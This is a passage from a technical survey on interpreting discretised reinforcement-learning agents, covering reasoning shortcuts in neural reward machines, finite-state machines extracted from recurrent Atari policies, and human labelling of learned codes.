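Another obstacle is that Bortolotti and colleagues assume the learned and true concepts have the same possible values, which is rarely true for agents. Latplan, for example, has far more possible codes than its puzzle has arrangements. If codes 17 and 40 both mean "door", a person can give them the same name without losing anything, but a one-to-one renaming cannot map both to a single concept. An agent with too few codes has to use the same code for different concepts. Marconato and colleagues call the case where the two concept spaces differ in size "open and so far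 unexplored" and expect that it would probably increase the number of shortcuts.

The experiments also provide little evidence about which failure is most common in agents. The concept-based models learned mostly from labels that required few distinctions, which encouraged collapse, whereas DreamerV2's codes depend mainly on image reconstruction, which discourages it. Entanglement may therefore be the bigger obstacle to interpreting an agent like DreamerV2, though none of these experiments tested that.

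### Whether "shortcut" is the right word

Someone could object that a network with no intended vocabulary cannot take a shortcut. For example, a network that ignores the exact digits on the odd-or-even task has not taken a shortcut, because the task never required them.

The objection is correct about codes considered on their own. Bortolotti and colleagues accept that several vocabularies may suit the same task, and that the number of shortcuts depends on which one people choose. A network that records only whether a digit is odd or even has collapsed ten values into two if the true concepts are the ten digits, but it can be correct if the true concepts are "odd" and "even".

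However, people always interpret an agent's decisions using their own concepts. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) define interpretable representations as ones that let a machine communicate with a particular person. For example, they note that a doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" in an explanation that would mean nothing to a patient. They argue that the concepts must be separate from one another and also match those the person understands.

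The staircase light could have two such readers. A resident can learn everything she wants to know about the light from a network that records only whether the switches differ, but an electrician who wants to know the position of each switch cannot get it from the same codes. Neither reader is mistaken about the network, and labelled photographs can settle whether a renaming connects its codes to the electrician's concepts. An unnamed code is therefore wrong only relative to a vocabulary. If an agent's designers never chose a vocabulary, it is more accurate to say that its codes do not match a reader's concepts than to call them shortcuts.

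A wrong rule, by contrast, can cause errors however people describe the network's inputs. For example, the network that subtracts one digit's code from the other fails on an even digit followed by an odd one, whether people describe its inputs as ten digits or as odd and even numbers.

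## Shortcuts in reward machines learned from raw observations

The rules in the previous two sections apply to one example at a time, such as a driving scene or a pair of digits. A reinforcement learning agent may also need rules about sequences of events, because some rewards depend on what it did earlier.

Few researchers have studied reasoning shortcuts in agents directly. Badreddine and Spranger (2019) and Amador and Gierasimczuk (2025) both added logical rules to agents that play Garnelo and colleagues' game of crosses and circles. Marconato and colleagues report that no shortcuts arose, but only because both systems had help designed for that game. Both divided the screen into 25 patches, one for each grid cell. The first also used pretrained shape detectors, and the second had extra knowledge of how the game works. A group at Sapienza University of Rome has studied shortcuts without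 such help, using a reward machine.

### Rewards that depend on the past

*Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) uses a small grid world inspired by Minecraft, with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a cell of lava. In one task, the agent has to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door at least once, in any order. The gem and the empty cells are irrelevant to this task.

At each step, the agent sees an image of itself in the grid. When it stands on the door, the image is the same whether or not it has already visited the pickaxe and the lava, so the image cannot show whether the task is complete. In a Markov decision process, the current state and action determine the reward. Here the reward also depends on the agent's history, so researchers call it non-Markovian.

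A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads symbols from the agent's history and outputs rewards. It consists of a set of symbols, a set of states including a starting state, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and a reward for each state. A labelling function maps each image to a symbol. In the visiting task, the symbols are "pickaxe", "lava", "door", "gem" and "empty cell", and there are eight states, one for each set of required items visited so far. If the machine reads "lava" in the state "pickaxe visited", it moves to "pickaxe and lava visited", but if it reads "gem", it stays in the same state. *RM-VLM* (2026) defines the machine slightly differently, so that it can read several true statements at once and gives rewards for moving between states.

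The image and the machine's state together contain everything the reward depends on, so ordinary reinforcement learning works again if the agent receives both. But users must write a labelling function by hand for each environment and task, as Krug and Neider (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*. Their alternative uses formulas that test the observation directly. Such formulas are easy to imagine for an observation of two coordinates, but a 64 by 64 pixel colour image has 12,288 numbers, and few people could write a formula over them that means "pickaxe".

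### Learning the symbols from rewards

A Neural Reward Machine replaces the labelling function with a neural network called the grounder. The designers still supply the automaton, which specifies that the agent must visit a pickaxe, lava and a door, but not what any of them looks like.

The grounder outputs a probability for each symbol, and the machine therefore keeps a probability for each of its states. At step t, it computes

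pₜ = g(sₜ)

qₜ = Σᵢ pₜ[i] · (qₜ₋₁Mᵢ)

rₜ = qₜR,

where g is the grounder, sₜ is the image, pₜ[i] is the probability of symbol i, qₜ is the list of state probabilities and rₜ is the list of probabilities for each possible reward. The matrix Mᵢ records where symbol i leads from each state, and R records the reward of each state. When the automaton is known, the entries of these matrices are all 0 or 1.

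Suppose the agent's first step takes it to the pickaxe, and the grounder gives "pickaxe" probability 0.5, "lava" 0.3, and "gem" and "empty cell" 0.1 each. The machine then gives probability 0.5 to "pickaxe visited", 0.3 to "lava visited" and 0.2 to "nothing visited", so it predicts the reward for having visited one item with probability 0.8. The agent does receive this reward, so the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22.

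Every operation in the three equations has a gradient, so training can adjust the grounder to reduce this loss. Making the grounder more certain of "pickaxe" would reduce it, but making it more certain of "lava" would work equally well. If the agent then reaches the lava and the grounder labels both images "pickaxe", the machine predicts no progress even though the real reward rises. Training therefore pushes the grounder to give the two images different symbols, but the reward doesn't determine which symbol each image should get.

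The agent learns its policy and its grounding together. It records each episode as a sequence of images and rewards, and the grounder trains on these records every 120 episodes. The policy receives the image and the reward machine's state probabilities. These probabilities are unreliable at first because the grounder starts with random weights.

Umili and colleagues found that a reward given only at the end of the task did not train the grounder well. They argue that failed episodes would then give it no feedback, and that a success would show only that the last image was one of the three required items. They therefore made the reward rise as the machine gets closer to its final state. In the visiting task, this gives four reward levels, which show how many of the three items the agent has visited but not which ones.

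### Shortcuts that more data cannot remove

In *Grounding LTLf Specifications in Image Sequences*, Umili, Capobianco and De Giacomo had earlier trained a network to recognise symbols in sequences of images. They labelled each sequence only by whether it satisfied a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The visiting task, for example, is written "F pickaxe and F lava and F door", where F means "at some point". They called a symbol ungroundable if another symbol could replace it without changing the formula's meaning, but gave no method for finding such replacements.

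*Neural Reward Machines* defines unremovable reasoning shortcuts using a map α that replaces each symbol with a symbol from the same set, possibly itself. The map fits the task if, for every possible sequence, the automaton gives the same rewards before and after the replacement. A map that fits and changes at least one symbol is an unremovable reasoning shortcut. This definition applies the earlier condition for a fixed rule to sequences and complete data. The shortcut is unremovable because the task itself permits it, so no amount of experience with this task can exclude it.

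#### Twenty-four maps for one task

Umili and colleagues report that 24 maps fit the visiting task. They give only the total, but a reader can derive it by hand from their definition.

The pickaxe, the lava and the door each raise the reward on a first visit, so the map must replace each of them with one of these three symbols. It can't give two of them the same symbol, because visiting both raises the reward twice. The map can only permute the three, which allows 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 choices. Gems and empty cells never raise the reward, so each can become "gem" or "empty cell", which allows 2 × 2 = 4 choices. This gives 6 × 4 = 24 maps in total.

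One of the 24 maps leaves every symbol unchanged, so the other 23 are shortcuts. Twelve maps give gems and empty cells the same symbol, which is concept collapse. The other 12 keep all five symbols distinct, and 11 of these are renamings that attach at least two names to the wrong things. Umili and colleagues call every map a "renaming", including those that merge symbols, so the total doesn't show how many shortcuts lose information.

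The rising reward makes the grounding easier to learn from a limited number of episodes, but it does not remove any of these shortcuts. The same 24 maps would fit the complete data if the agent received a reward only for completing the task.

#### The search algorithm

There are 5⁵ = 3,125 maps from five symbols to themselves. For each map, a brute-force search checks whether the automaton is still equivalent to the original after the map replaces its symbols. Testing every sequence is impossible because sequences can be arbitrarily long.

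The algorithm in *Neural Reward Machines* starts by testing all the maps on all sequences of one symbol. It discards every map that changes the reward for any of these sequences, since a map that fails on a short sequence also fails on every longer sequence that begins with it. It then adds another symbol to the sequences and tests the remaining maps again.

Two rules keep the sequences from growing forever. The algorithm stops extending a sequence when both the original and its replacement have reached states that the automaton never leaves, such as the end of the task. It also skips any added symbol that leaves the automaton's state unchanged in both versions. For instance, seeing a second gem adds no information. When no sequences are left to extend, the remaining maps are those that fit.

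In the visiting task, the sequences of one symbol reduce the 3,125 maps to 108, because they exclude any map that replaces a required item with a gem or an empty cell, or the reverse. The 108 still include maps that replace both the pickaxe and the lava with "lava". These maps turn the sequence "pickaxe, lava" into "lava, lava", which earns a lower reward. The sequences of two symbols therefore exclude every map that replaces two required items with the same symbol, which leaves 24.

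For the eight tasks that Umili and colleagues tested, the algorithm took about 3 seconds in total, compared with about 56 minutes for brute force. But it still starts from every possible map, and there are ten billion maps for ten symbols. The stopping rules also suit tasks in which the automaton only moves forward. If a task required the agent to patrol between two rooms indefinitely, the automaton's state would keep changing without reaching an end, and neither rule would stop the sequences from growing.

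#### Counts for the eight tasks

Each task in the table has five symbols. The totals come from Umili and colleagues and include the correct map. The last two columns extend the calculation for the visiting task to the other tasks, and the results agree with all eight totals.

| Task | Maps that fit | All symbols kept distinct | Some symbols merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a and b | 54 | 12 | 42 |
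| Visit a, b and c | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Visit a, then b | 27 | 6 | 21 |
| Visit a, then b, and c at any time | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Visit a and b, never c | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Visit a and b, never c or d | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Visit a, then b, never c | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Visit a, then b, never c or d | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Requiring a fixed order halves the count from 54 to 27, because a and b can no longer be swapped. Most of the other maps come from symbols that are irrelevant to the task. In "visit a and b", there are three such symbols, and each can map to any of the three, which gives 3³ = 27 possibilities for these symbols alone.

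Umili and colleagues call their counts "relatively low", since at most 54 of the 3,125 maps fit. A later survey by Marconato and colleagues, including Umili, describes the result of the same analysis as "an extremely high number" of shortcuts. The first description suits these small tasks better, but the number would grow quickly in a richer environment. With three items to visit and seven irrelevant symbols instead of two, 6 × 7⁷ (about 4.9 million) maps would fit. Neither figure measures how likely a network is to learn a shortcut, because training does not choose among the maps at random.

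### What the agents learned

Umili and colleagues tested the eight tasks in two versions of the grid world, one that gave the agent its coordinates and one that gave it an image of 64 by 64 pixels. They compared three agents that used the same reinforcement learning algorithm but had different information. The first had a reward machine with the correct labelling function, and the second had a Neural Reward Machine. The third had a recurrent neural network, which learns its own memory, and was given no information about the task's structure. They trained each agent five times on each task, for 10,000 episodes.

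The Neural Reward Machine earned almost as much reward as the machine with correct labels, especially when the agent saw coordinates. The recurrent network generally did much worse and often settled early on a poor strategy, particularly in tasks with something to avoid. So an automaton can help an agent even if nobody tells the agent what the symbols look like.

However, these results measure only reward, and a grounder that swaps the pickaxe and the lava could earn as much as a correct one. The items also stayed in the same places. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) point out that with a fixed layout, learning a symbol is as easy as recognising one image. Their version of the grid world was larger and moved the items in every episode, so a network had to recognise a pickaxe wherever it was.

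A fixed layout also allows more wrong groundings than the 24 counted above. That number is correct only if the grounder treats all empty cells alike, but a network can learn a separate label for each cell. In a grid with 12 empty cells and one gem, each of the 13 cells could be labelled "gem" or "empty cell", so 6 × 2¹³ = 49,152 groundings would fit the visiting task.

### Harmless on one task, harmful on the next

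According to Marconato and colleagues, the shortcuts in these tasks do not harm learning on a single task, because the agent can still distinguish everything relevant to it. They are right that the agent can do this, since a map that fits can merge two symbols only if exchanging them never changes the reward. But their explanation that the shortcuts only rename concepts and do not merge any is too strong. In the visiting task, 12 of the 24 maps merge gems with empty cells.

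Suppose the grounder has swapped the pickaxe and the lava. After the agent visits the pickaxe, the machine's state is "lava visited", and the items left to visit appear to be the pickaxe and the door. The policy learns from rewards, not from these names, to go to the lava or the door in this state, and it completes the task as quickly as an agent with the correct grounding. A person reading the machine's state would think the agent had forgotten the pickaxe and was returning to the lava for no reason.

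The swap causes errors when the agent reuses the grounder for a different task, as Marconato and colleagues warn. If the new task is "visit the pickaxe, then the door", the machine will mark the first step complete when the agent reaches the lava. Of the 24 maps that fit the original task, only the four that leave the pickaxe, lava and door unchanged also fit this one. If the new task is to visit the gem, a grounder that labels every empty cell "gem" will signal success almost immediately, and one that labels the gem "empty cell" will never signal it.

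Training one grounder on many tasks at once can exclude some of these errors, and Pannacci and colleagues measured grounding accuracies above 95% with this approach.

### Learning the automaton as well

The designers of a Neural Reward Machine must know the structure of the task. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) removes this requirement with a system that learns the grounder and the automaton's transitions and rewards together, using only the agent's observations and rewards.

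It uses the same three equations, but the matrices M and R start out unknown. Training adjusts a table of numbers for each, and a softmax turns every row into probabilities. As in Latplan, a low temperature pushes these probabilities towards 0 and 1, so the machine behaves more like an ordinary automaton. Dewidar and Umili set the temperature to 0.5.

The designers still choose how many symbols and states the machine can have. Dewidar and Umili gave it five symbols, the true number for these tasks, and either 5 or 30 states. They acknowledge that assuming this number of symbols is known is unrealistic in many settings, and plan to test rough estimates of it.

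Dewidar and Umili repeated the earlier experiments, with the same eight tasks, two kinds of observation and five random starting points for each task and method. They compared the learned machine with a recurrent network. The machine generally earned more reward, and its advantage was largest in tasks with something to avoid. They attribute this to the immediate penalty for touching a forbidden item, which gives the machine a clear signal early in training. The machine earned almost the same reward with 5 states as with 30.

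Since the designers no longer name the symbols or fix the automaton, more groundings fit the visiting task. An automaton with enough states can adapt to any grounding that gives the pickaxe, the lava and the door different codes and does not reuse those codes for gems or empty cells. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 240 such groundings, compared with 24 when the automaton is fixed. Half of them only rename the five symbols, while the rest give gems and empty cells the same code, which makes them joint reasoning shortcuts if a reader's vocabulary separates the two.

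### Is the learned machine more explainable?

Dewidar and Umili write that their approach is "far more explainable" than ordinary deep reinforcement learning, because automata are finite and compact. They have a point about structure, since a five-state automaton can be drawn on one page, and a reader can follow which codes lead from one state to another. A recurrent network's memory is a long list of continuous numbers, which can't be drawn as a diagram.

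But Dewidar and Umili present only reward curves as evidence. They do not compare the learned automata with the true ones, check which items the codes respond to, or test whether anyone can use a learned automaton to explain or predict an agent's behaviour.

Some learned machines may also be harder to read than a hand-drawn automaton. A machine with 5 symbols and 30 states has 5 × 30 × 30 = 4,500 transition probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, training can bring these close to 0 or 1 but is not guaranteed to. The policy also receives a probability for every state instead of a single current state.

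An exact automaton for visiting three items in any order needs eight states, because each set of visited items leaves different work to do. The five-state machines in the results must therefore either make mistakes on this task, so that their diagrams misdescribe it, or store extra information in the exact values of their probabilities, which the diagrams leave out. The policy could still earn a high reward in either case, since it may cope with an imperfect memory.

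Even a perfect automaton would explain only part of the agent's behaviour. It records progress through the task, while a separate neural network chooses each move from the observation and that record. A reader who knows what the states and codes stand for might learn from "state 3, code 2, therefore state 5" that the agent has just completed a step, but not why it then turned left.

### Removing spare symbols and states

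Umili and Capobianco (2025) try to make learned machines smaller. According to a survey by Marconato and colleagues, their algorithm uses shortcut detection to jointly minimise the number of symbols and automaton states. The survey describes the resulting knowledge as "significantly more compact and explainable", but gives no measurements.

The visiting task suggests how shortcut detection could help. Some of the maps that fit this task merge gems with empty cells, so one code can cover both without losing information the task requires. Four codes are then enough: one each for the pickaxe, the lava and the door, and one for everything else. Two states can also be merged if they give the same rewards for every possible future sequence. A machine that had learned the task exactly with 30 states could shrink to eight.

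Shortcuts are useful here because the merges that fit a task show which distinctions are unnecessary for it. A person would find 4 codes and 8 states easier to study than 5 codes and 30 states, but she could not tell from any single code of the four when the agent was standing on the gem.

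## What people can and cannot read from discretised agents

An automaton diagram is useful only if a person can learn something true about the agent from it. Some researchers have tried to interpret trained agents by turning an agent's memory into a finite-state machine and studying the diagram. Others have collected the screens on which each code appeared and described what those screens have in common.

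### Turning a trained memory into a finite-state machine

A recurrent policy chooses its actions from a continuous memory. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, discretised this memory after training with a quantised bottleneck network. This is an autoencoder in which each unit of the middle layer can only output −1, 0 or 1. The method has five steps:

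1. Run the trained agent and record its memory and the features it computes from each image.
2. Train one bottleneck network to rebuild the memory and another to rebuild the features.
3. Insert both into the agent, so that the later layers receive only what the discrete codes preserve.
4. If the score drops, train the new network to match the action probabilities of the original one.
5. Run the agent again and list every memory code, observation code and transition that occurs.

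The result is a Moore machine, a finite automaton with one action attached to each state. If state 12 has the action "up", the agent moves up whenever it is in state 12, and the next observation code determines which state follows.

The middle value, 0, needs some help during training. The usual activation function, tanh, is steep around zero, so few units would settle there. Koul and colleagues replaced it with

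φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x),

whose slope at zero is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. For an input of 0.2, tanh gives about 0.20, while φ gives about 0.03.

They first tried the method on three artificial tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine. One task required only the current observation, one only memory, and one both. They used four bottleneck sizes for each task and recovered the correct machine in 11 of the 12 cases. To do this, they had to minimise the extracted machines by merging states and observation codes wherever this left the recorded behaviour unchanged.

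They then extracted machines from agents that played six Atari games. The ranges in the table cover four bottleneck sizes.

| Game | Score of the network | Score of the machine | States before minimising | States after | Observation codes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
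| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

A bottleneck of 64 units has 3⁶⁴ possible codes, or about 3 × 10³⁰, so a few hundred states for Pong is very few.

Koul and colleagues concluded from the small machines that the Freeway agent always moves up, and that the Bowling agent plays an opening sequence and then repeats a loop, whatever is on the screen. In the Pong machine, each observation code leads to the same state regardless of the previous state, so they concluded that the agent reacts to the current image and needs no memory. They found that the other three agents use both memory and observations. They left a full analysis of what the Atari codes mean to future work.

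The scores for Breakout and Space Invaders show that a machine can differ from the agent it came from. After clearing the first board in Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The machine never pressed it and ran out of time, because the bottleneck networks reconstructed this rare situation poorly. Someone studying the machine might conclude that the agent had never learned to start the second board, when in fact the discretisation removed this ability.

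### How a second study changed the readings

Two members of that team later revisited the method in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) and found the minimised machines hard to interpret. In Pong, for example, four frames that look quite different to a person all led into the same state. Minimising preserves the agent's actions but doesn't ensure that similar situations stay together.

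It can also make a memorised routine look like a reaction. Suppose an agent plays a deterministic game, in which the same actions always have the same results. It sees frames A, B and C in that order and moves up, up and down. A machine that only counts steps would produce these moves, but so would a memoryless machine with the rule "up for A or B, down for C". We cannot tell the two apart from recordings of the agent, because frame C never appears at the first step. Pong is close to this case. Before minimisation, its machines had 371 to 374 observation codes for 373 to 383 states, so most codes probably occurred in only one state. This may be why the minimised machine appeared to need no memory.

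Danesh and colleagues therefore started from the full machine and simplified only the diagram. They replaced each chain of states that has no branches with a single arrow and merged parallel arrows. The states that remain are decision points, where the next state depends on what the agent observes. This reduced a Pong machine with 384 states to a diagram with one decision point, state 197. The agent reached it once per round and then entered one of three loops.

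To find out what this choice depended on, they compared two frames that led to different loops. For each feature f that had different codes in the two frames, they calculated a score for every pixel such that

sum of the pixel scores = f(first frame) − f(second frame).

If the feature was 0.9 in one frame and −0.3 in the other, the pixel scores would add up to 1.2, and the pixels with the largest scores would contribute most to the difference. The two frames were almost identical, but the agent had learned different loops for odd and even rounds, in which the ball's starting position differs very slightly. The scores were highest around the ball and the tips of the paddles, which seems a sensible basis for a decision in Pong.

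Functional pruning is a way to test whether an agent's choice of branch matters. It removes one branch at a time, sends the agent down the most common branch instead, and keeps the change if the score stays within a set tolerance. In Pong, the method could remove every branch but one without the agent losing a point. The agent could win 21 points with a fixed sequence of moves, without using the screen.

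The same was true of all seven Atari games they studied. One Space Invaders machine had 102 decision points, and they removed all of them without changing its score of 1,820. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is odd or even. The driver's choice of route depends on the thermometer, but the trip would go just as well without it.

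These results changed the earlier readings of several games. The Pong agent no longer seemed to need to react to each image. The Space Invaders and Breakout agents did respond to the screen, but their scores did not depend on it. In Boxing, the full machine had 1,274 states and no decision points even before pruning, while its minimised version had 19 states, all of them decision points. The apparent decisions were therefore a product of minimising. However, the two studies examined different networks. The Bowling machines had a single observation code in the first study and more than 500 in the second.

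The findings also depend on the games being deterministic. A fixed sequence of moves can win such a game, although a network will not necessarily learn one. When Danesh and colleagues tried Atari games with added randomness, different episodes passed through mostly different states, and the machines were hard to analyse. They do not know whether their method failed or the networks had stored many separate routines.

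#### Smaller machines and named inputs

The method produced clearer explanations for two simple control tasks. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The pruned machine had four states and two decision points, and still got the maximum score of 500. Danesh and colleagues plotted the observation codes against the agent's inputs and found that the agent switched from pushing left to pushing right once the pole's velocity passed a threshold. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part pendulum up to a given height, it alternated between two states, pushing in opposite directions to build up momentum.

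Having fewer states did not make the Acrobot machine easier to read. The minimised machine had three states, one fewer than the pruned machine, but each state was connected to all the others, and Danesh and colleagues could not find a clear description of the machine. The smaller automata that Umili and Capobianco aim to learn may therefore be no easier to interpret.

The inputs in these tasks also have names, so a researcher can plot a code against "pole velocity". In Atari games, the input is only pixels. Even with named inputs, Danesh and colleagues found two Lunar Lander machines difficult to describe concisely. After pruning, one still had 184 decision points and the other had 230, although distance to the ground was usually the most important input.

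### What survives without names

Without knowing what any code stands for, a person can count a machine's states, follow its transitions, find its loops and test whether a branch affects the score. Sometimes they can even explain the agent completely. The Freeway machine needs no labels because its only state has the action "up", which the game's designers defined.

Formal checks can also treat memory states as numbers with no assigned meaning. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) uses a quantised bottleneck to turn a recurrent policy into a finite-state controller for tasks in which the agent cannot see the whole state of its environment. Three units with three values each allow at most 27 memory states. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) extracts a finite memory in a similar way. To check such a controller, a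 program needs a record of which memory state follows which, and which action each one leads to. If the requirement is "never enter the lava", somebody still has to define "lava" in the model of the environment.

Some of these structural facts depend as much on the discretisation as on the agent. Using two bottleneck sizes, Danesh and colleagues got Breakout machines with 2,479 and 1,659 states that both scored 404, so the number of states is a poor measure of the agent's complexity. The absence of decision points after pruning is more reliable, because it held for both bottleneck sizes in every Atari game they tested.

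Like "code 17, therefore go left", the diagram does not give the agent's reasons in human terms. People cannot turn it into a rule about objects, such as "if the ball is above the paddle, move up", because no term in it refers to a ball. They also cannot use it to predict much about new situations, because the machine contains only recorded transitions and has no entry for a kind of screen that never came up.

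### Clusters that people could describe

In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) tried to supply the missing descriptions. They used games from Procgen, a collection whose levels vary from one episode to the next, so similar situations do not always look alike. Their agent compresses its features to two numbers and assigns each pair to the nearest of eight codebook vectors. They kept only the part of the vector quantisation loss that moves the codebook vectors towards the features, so that the codes would follow the agent's own grouping. The policy receives both the code and the full features.

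Trained agents grouped screens by more than visual similarity. In the game Ninja, the average pixel distance between screens and the mean image of their cluster was 142 for the trained agent and 88 for an untrained one. In Jumper, the agent changed clusters at 58% of steps before training and 22% after, so it tended to stay in each cluster longer.

Zhang and colleagues described each cluster in words. In Ninja, for example, code 4 was a high jump during which the agent loses sight of the ledge below. They then paid 15 people to watch clips grouped by code. Each person judged two of the three games, so each game had ten raters. The raters gave the following average scores, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

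| Statement | Jumper | FruitBot | Ninja |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clips in each cluster consistently show the same skill | 4.24 | 4.10 | 4.30 |
| The clips match the description given | 4.36 | 4.16 | 4.20 |
| The skills help in understanding the game and the AI's decisions | 4.50 | 4.10 | 4.20 |

These scores suggest that the clusters were coherent enough for people to recognise. But the raters did not have to write the descriptions themselves or use them to predict anything. A more demanding test would have given some raters descriptions of other clusters, to see how readily people agree with any plausible text.

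Zhang and colleagues found that one of their good descriptions was misleading. In Jumper, the agent looks for a carrot using a radar that shows its direction and distance. They had described code 4 as "the agent is touching the carrot below", but when they erased the carrot from one frame with this code, the code stayed the same. From this and other frames in which no carrot was visible, they concluded that the code depended on the radar. One edited frame is little evidence for a general claim, but it shows that the code did not depend on the carrot being visible in that frame. The raters could not have discovered this from ordinary clips, because a nearby carrot and the radar reading usually appear together.

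Something similar happened in Ninja, where the agent has to reach a mushroom at the far right. Zhang and colleagues described code 7 as moving towards the right edge and touching the mushroom. In one episode, the code appeared next to a wall on the right with no mushroom in sight, and the agent walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time. A person who relied on the description would have expected the agent to finish the level. The codes still helped the researchers find the mistake.

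In both cases, the researchers looked at how a code responded to the image. They don't report changing a code to see how the agent would act. Changing one might have had little effect, because the policy could still use the full features.

#### Codes that determine the action

The concepts learned by Gomez and colleagues influence behaviour more directly. The team first trained ordinary agents on several tasks, then learned a classifier that assigns concepts to states so that, given the concept and the task, the full state adds as little information as possible about the action. A new policy then chose actions from the concept and the task alone.

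In tests, this policy controlled a simulated four-legged Ant that had to walk past walls and either seek or avoid green targets. The policy's final performance ranged from 4% better to 23% worse than that of an agent that used the full observations, so the codes kept most of what these tasks required. The agent also used the same codes across tasks. The entropy of the concepts, a measure of uncertainty about which one will come up, was 2.44, and knowing the task reduced it by only 0.19.

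The names of the concepts have weaker support, because Gomez and colleagues judged the meanings themselves. They coloured maps of the Ant's positions by code and read off meanings such as "wall to the right" and "target in the line of sight". For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they looked at two trajectories and a plot of several others, and found codes for an extended leg, jumping, landing and falling. When they split the Ant's concepts between two classifiers, one seemed to capture the type of object and the other its position, but the position classifier appeared to make more mistakes.

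The Ant's policy has one entry for each concept and task, so changing the code changes which entry the agent uses. This would make it easy to test the names people give to concepts. For example, a researcher could give the Ant the code for "wall to the right" in an open space and see whether it steers left.

### A sensible reading of Pong that was wrong

The clearest example of a convincing but mistaken explanation comes from agents that do not use codes. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary deep networks to play Pong. The agents scored 16.4 points on average, against 14.6 for a human player and −20.7 for random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the image that most influence a decision, marked the ball and both paddles. Anyone looking at these maps would reasonably but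 wrongly conclude that the agents were watching the ball in order to hit it.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent's paddle invisible. The opponent played as before and the ball was still visible, but the agents' scores fell to about the level of random play. The agents had learned to follow the opponent's paddle. The game moves this paddle towards the height of the ball, so the two are nearly always level. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between their heights was 99.6%.

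The researchers discovered the problem through a different agent, which chooses actions using predefined concepts such as the distance between two objects. Its decision tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and made little use of the ball. The named concepts let the researchers see this mistake but did not prevent it, and this agent failed just as badly when the opponent was invisible. After the researchers removed the opponent from the agent's inputs, it played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

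This failure comes from a spurious feature in a deep agent, and discretisation did not cause it. It differs from the reasoning shortcuts in earlier sections because the deep agents had no rules or named concepts to ground wrongly. However, a person who labels codes from ordinary screens can make the same mistake as someone who reads an importance map. Suppose one code comes up whenever the ball is near the top in Pong. The opponent's paddle is also near the top on almost all of those screens, so "the ball is high" and "the opponent is high" fit the examples about equally well. Collecting more screens from the normal game would hardly help.

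Pong also shows that people can learn little from an importance map about how an agent uses an object. The ball and paddles stood out in the study by Danesh and colleagues too, although that agent could have won without seeing either. The agents of Delfosse and colleagues, however, needed to see the opponent. Each team had to change either the agent's decision points or the game to find this out.

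### Predictions in changed games

A group at the same university later applied this kind of test to many more games using HackAtari, a program that changes a game by overwriting values in its memory. The first version, described in *HackAtari* (2024), had 50 variations of 16 games. By 2025, when Blüml, Tatai and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, it had more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

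Most of the variations make a game easier for people, or no harder. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. A person who believes an agent has learned to avoid cars would expect it to cross this road without trouble. In Space Invaders, one variation moves the protective shields one or three pixels to the right, a change players often do not notice.

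Blüml and colleagues tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 games, with 30 episodes per game for each agent. Every type of agent did significantly worse on the variations overall. Performance dropped least, by about 20%, for agents that use predefined concepts of the kind that exposed the problem in Pong. IMPALA, a deep agent with a more complex network, still scored above human level on average.

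They also recruited 128 people. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and one variation for 15 minutes each. They report that people, unlike the agents, kept up their performance on many of the variations. This supports their argument that added difficulty did not cause the agents to fail.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts, but a lower score alone does not identify the shortcut. An agent may depend on one wrong object, as in Pong, or its network may respond badly to images unlike those it trained on. None of the deep agents they tested discretised its features, so the results are only indirect evidence about labelled codes. But a label checked only in the original game may also be unreliable in a modified one, because a change that seems trivial to a person may alter which code the network produces.

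Neither of the two studies with human participants measured whether labels help people foresee such failures. The 128 players did not interpret any agents, and the 15 raters of the Procgen clips did not predict what an agent would do next. A study could measure this by showing one group the codes with their labels and another group the same codes with the labels shuffled, then asking both groups to predict the agent's moves in a changed game. If the first group did no better, the labels would not have helped them predict the agent's behaviour there, however well they seemed to match the original screens.

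## Ways to attach meaning to learned codes

Zhang and colleagues named their Procgen clusters by watching clips and writing down what they saw. A more systematic method is to label a sample of screens with the concepts they contain, then count how often each code occurs with each concept. This leaves the agent unchanged, while other methods change how the agent is trained or start from concepts that people have named in advance.

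### Matching codes to labelled screens

Suppose an agent has three codes, and a researcher labels ten screens with a door, ten with an enemy and ten with a key. If the agent has only renamed these concepts, she might get these counts:

| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Enemy | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Key | 10 | 0 | 0 |

She can label code 1 "key", code 2 "door" and code 3 "enemy". If the agent has merged doors with enemies, the counts might look like this:

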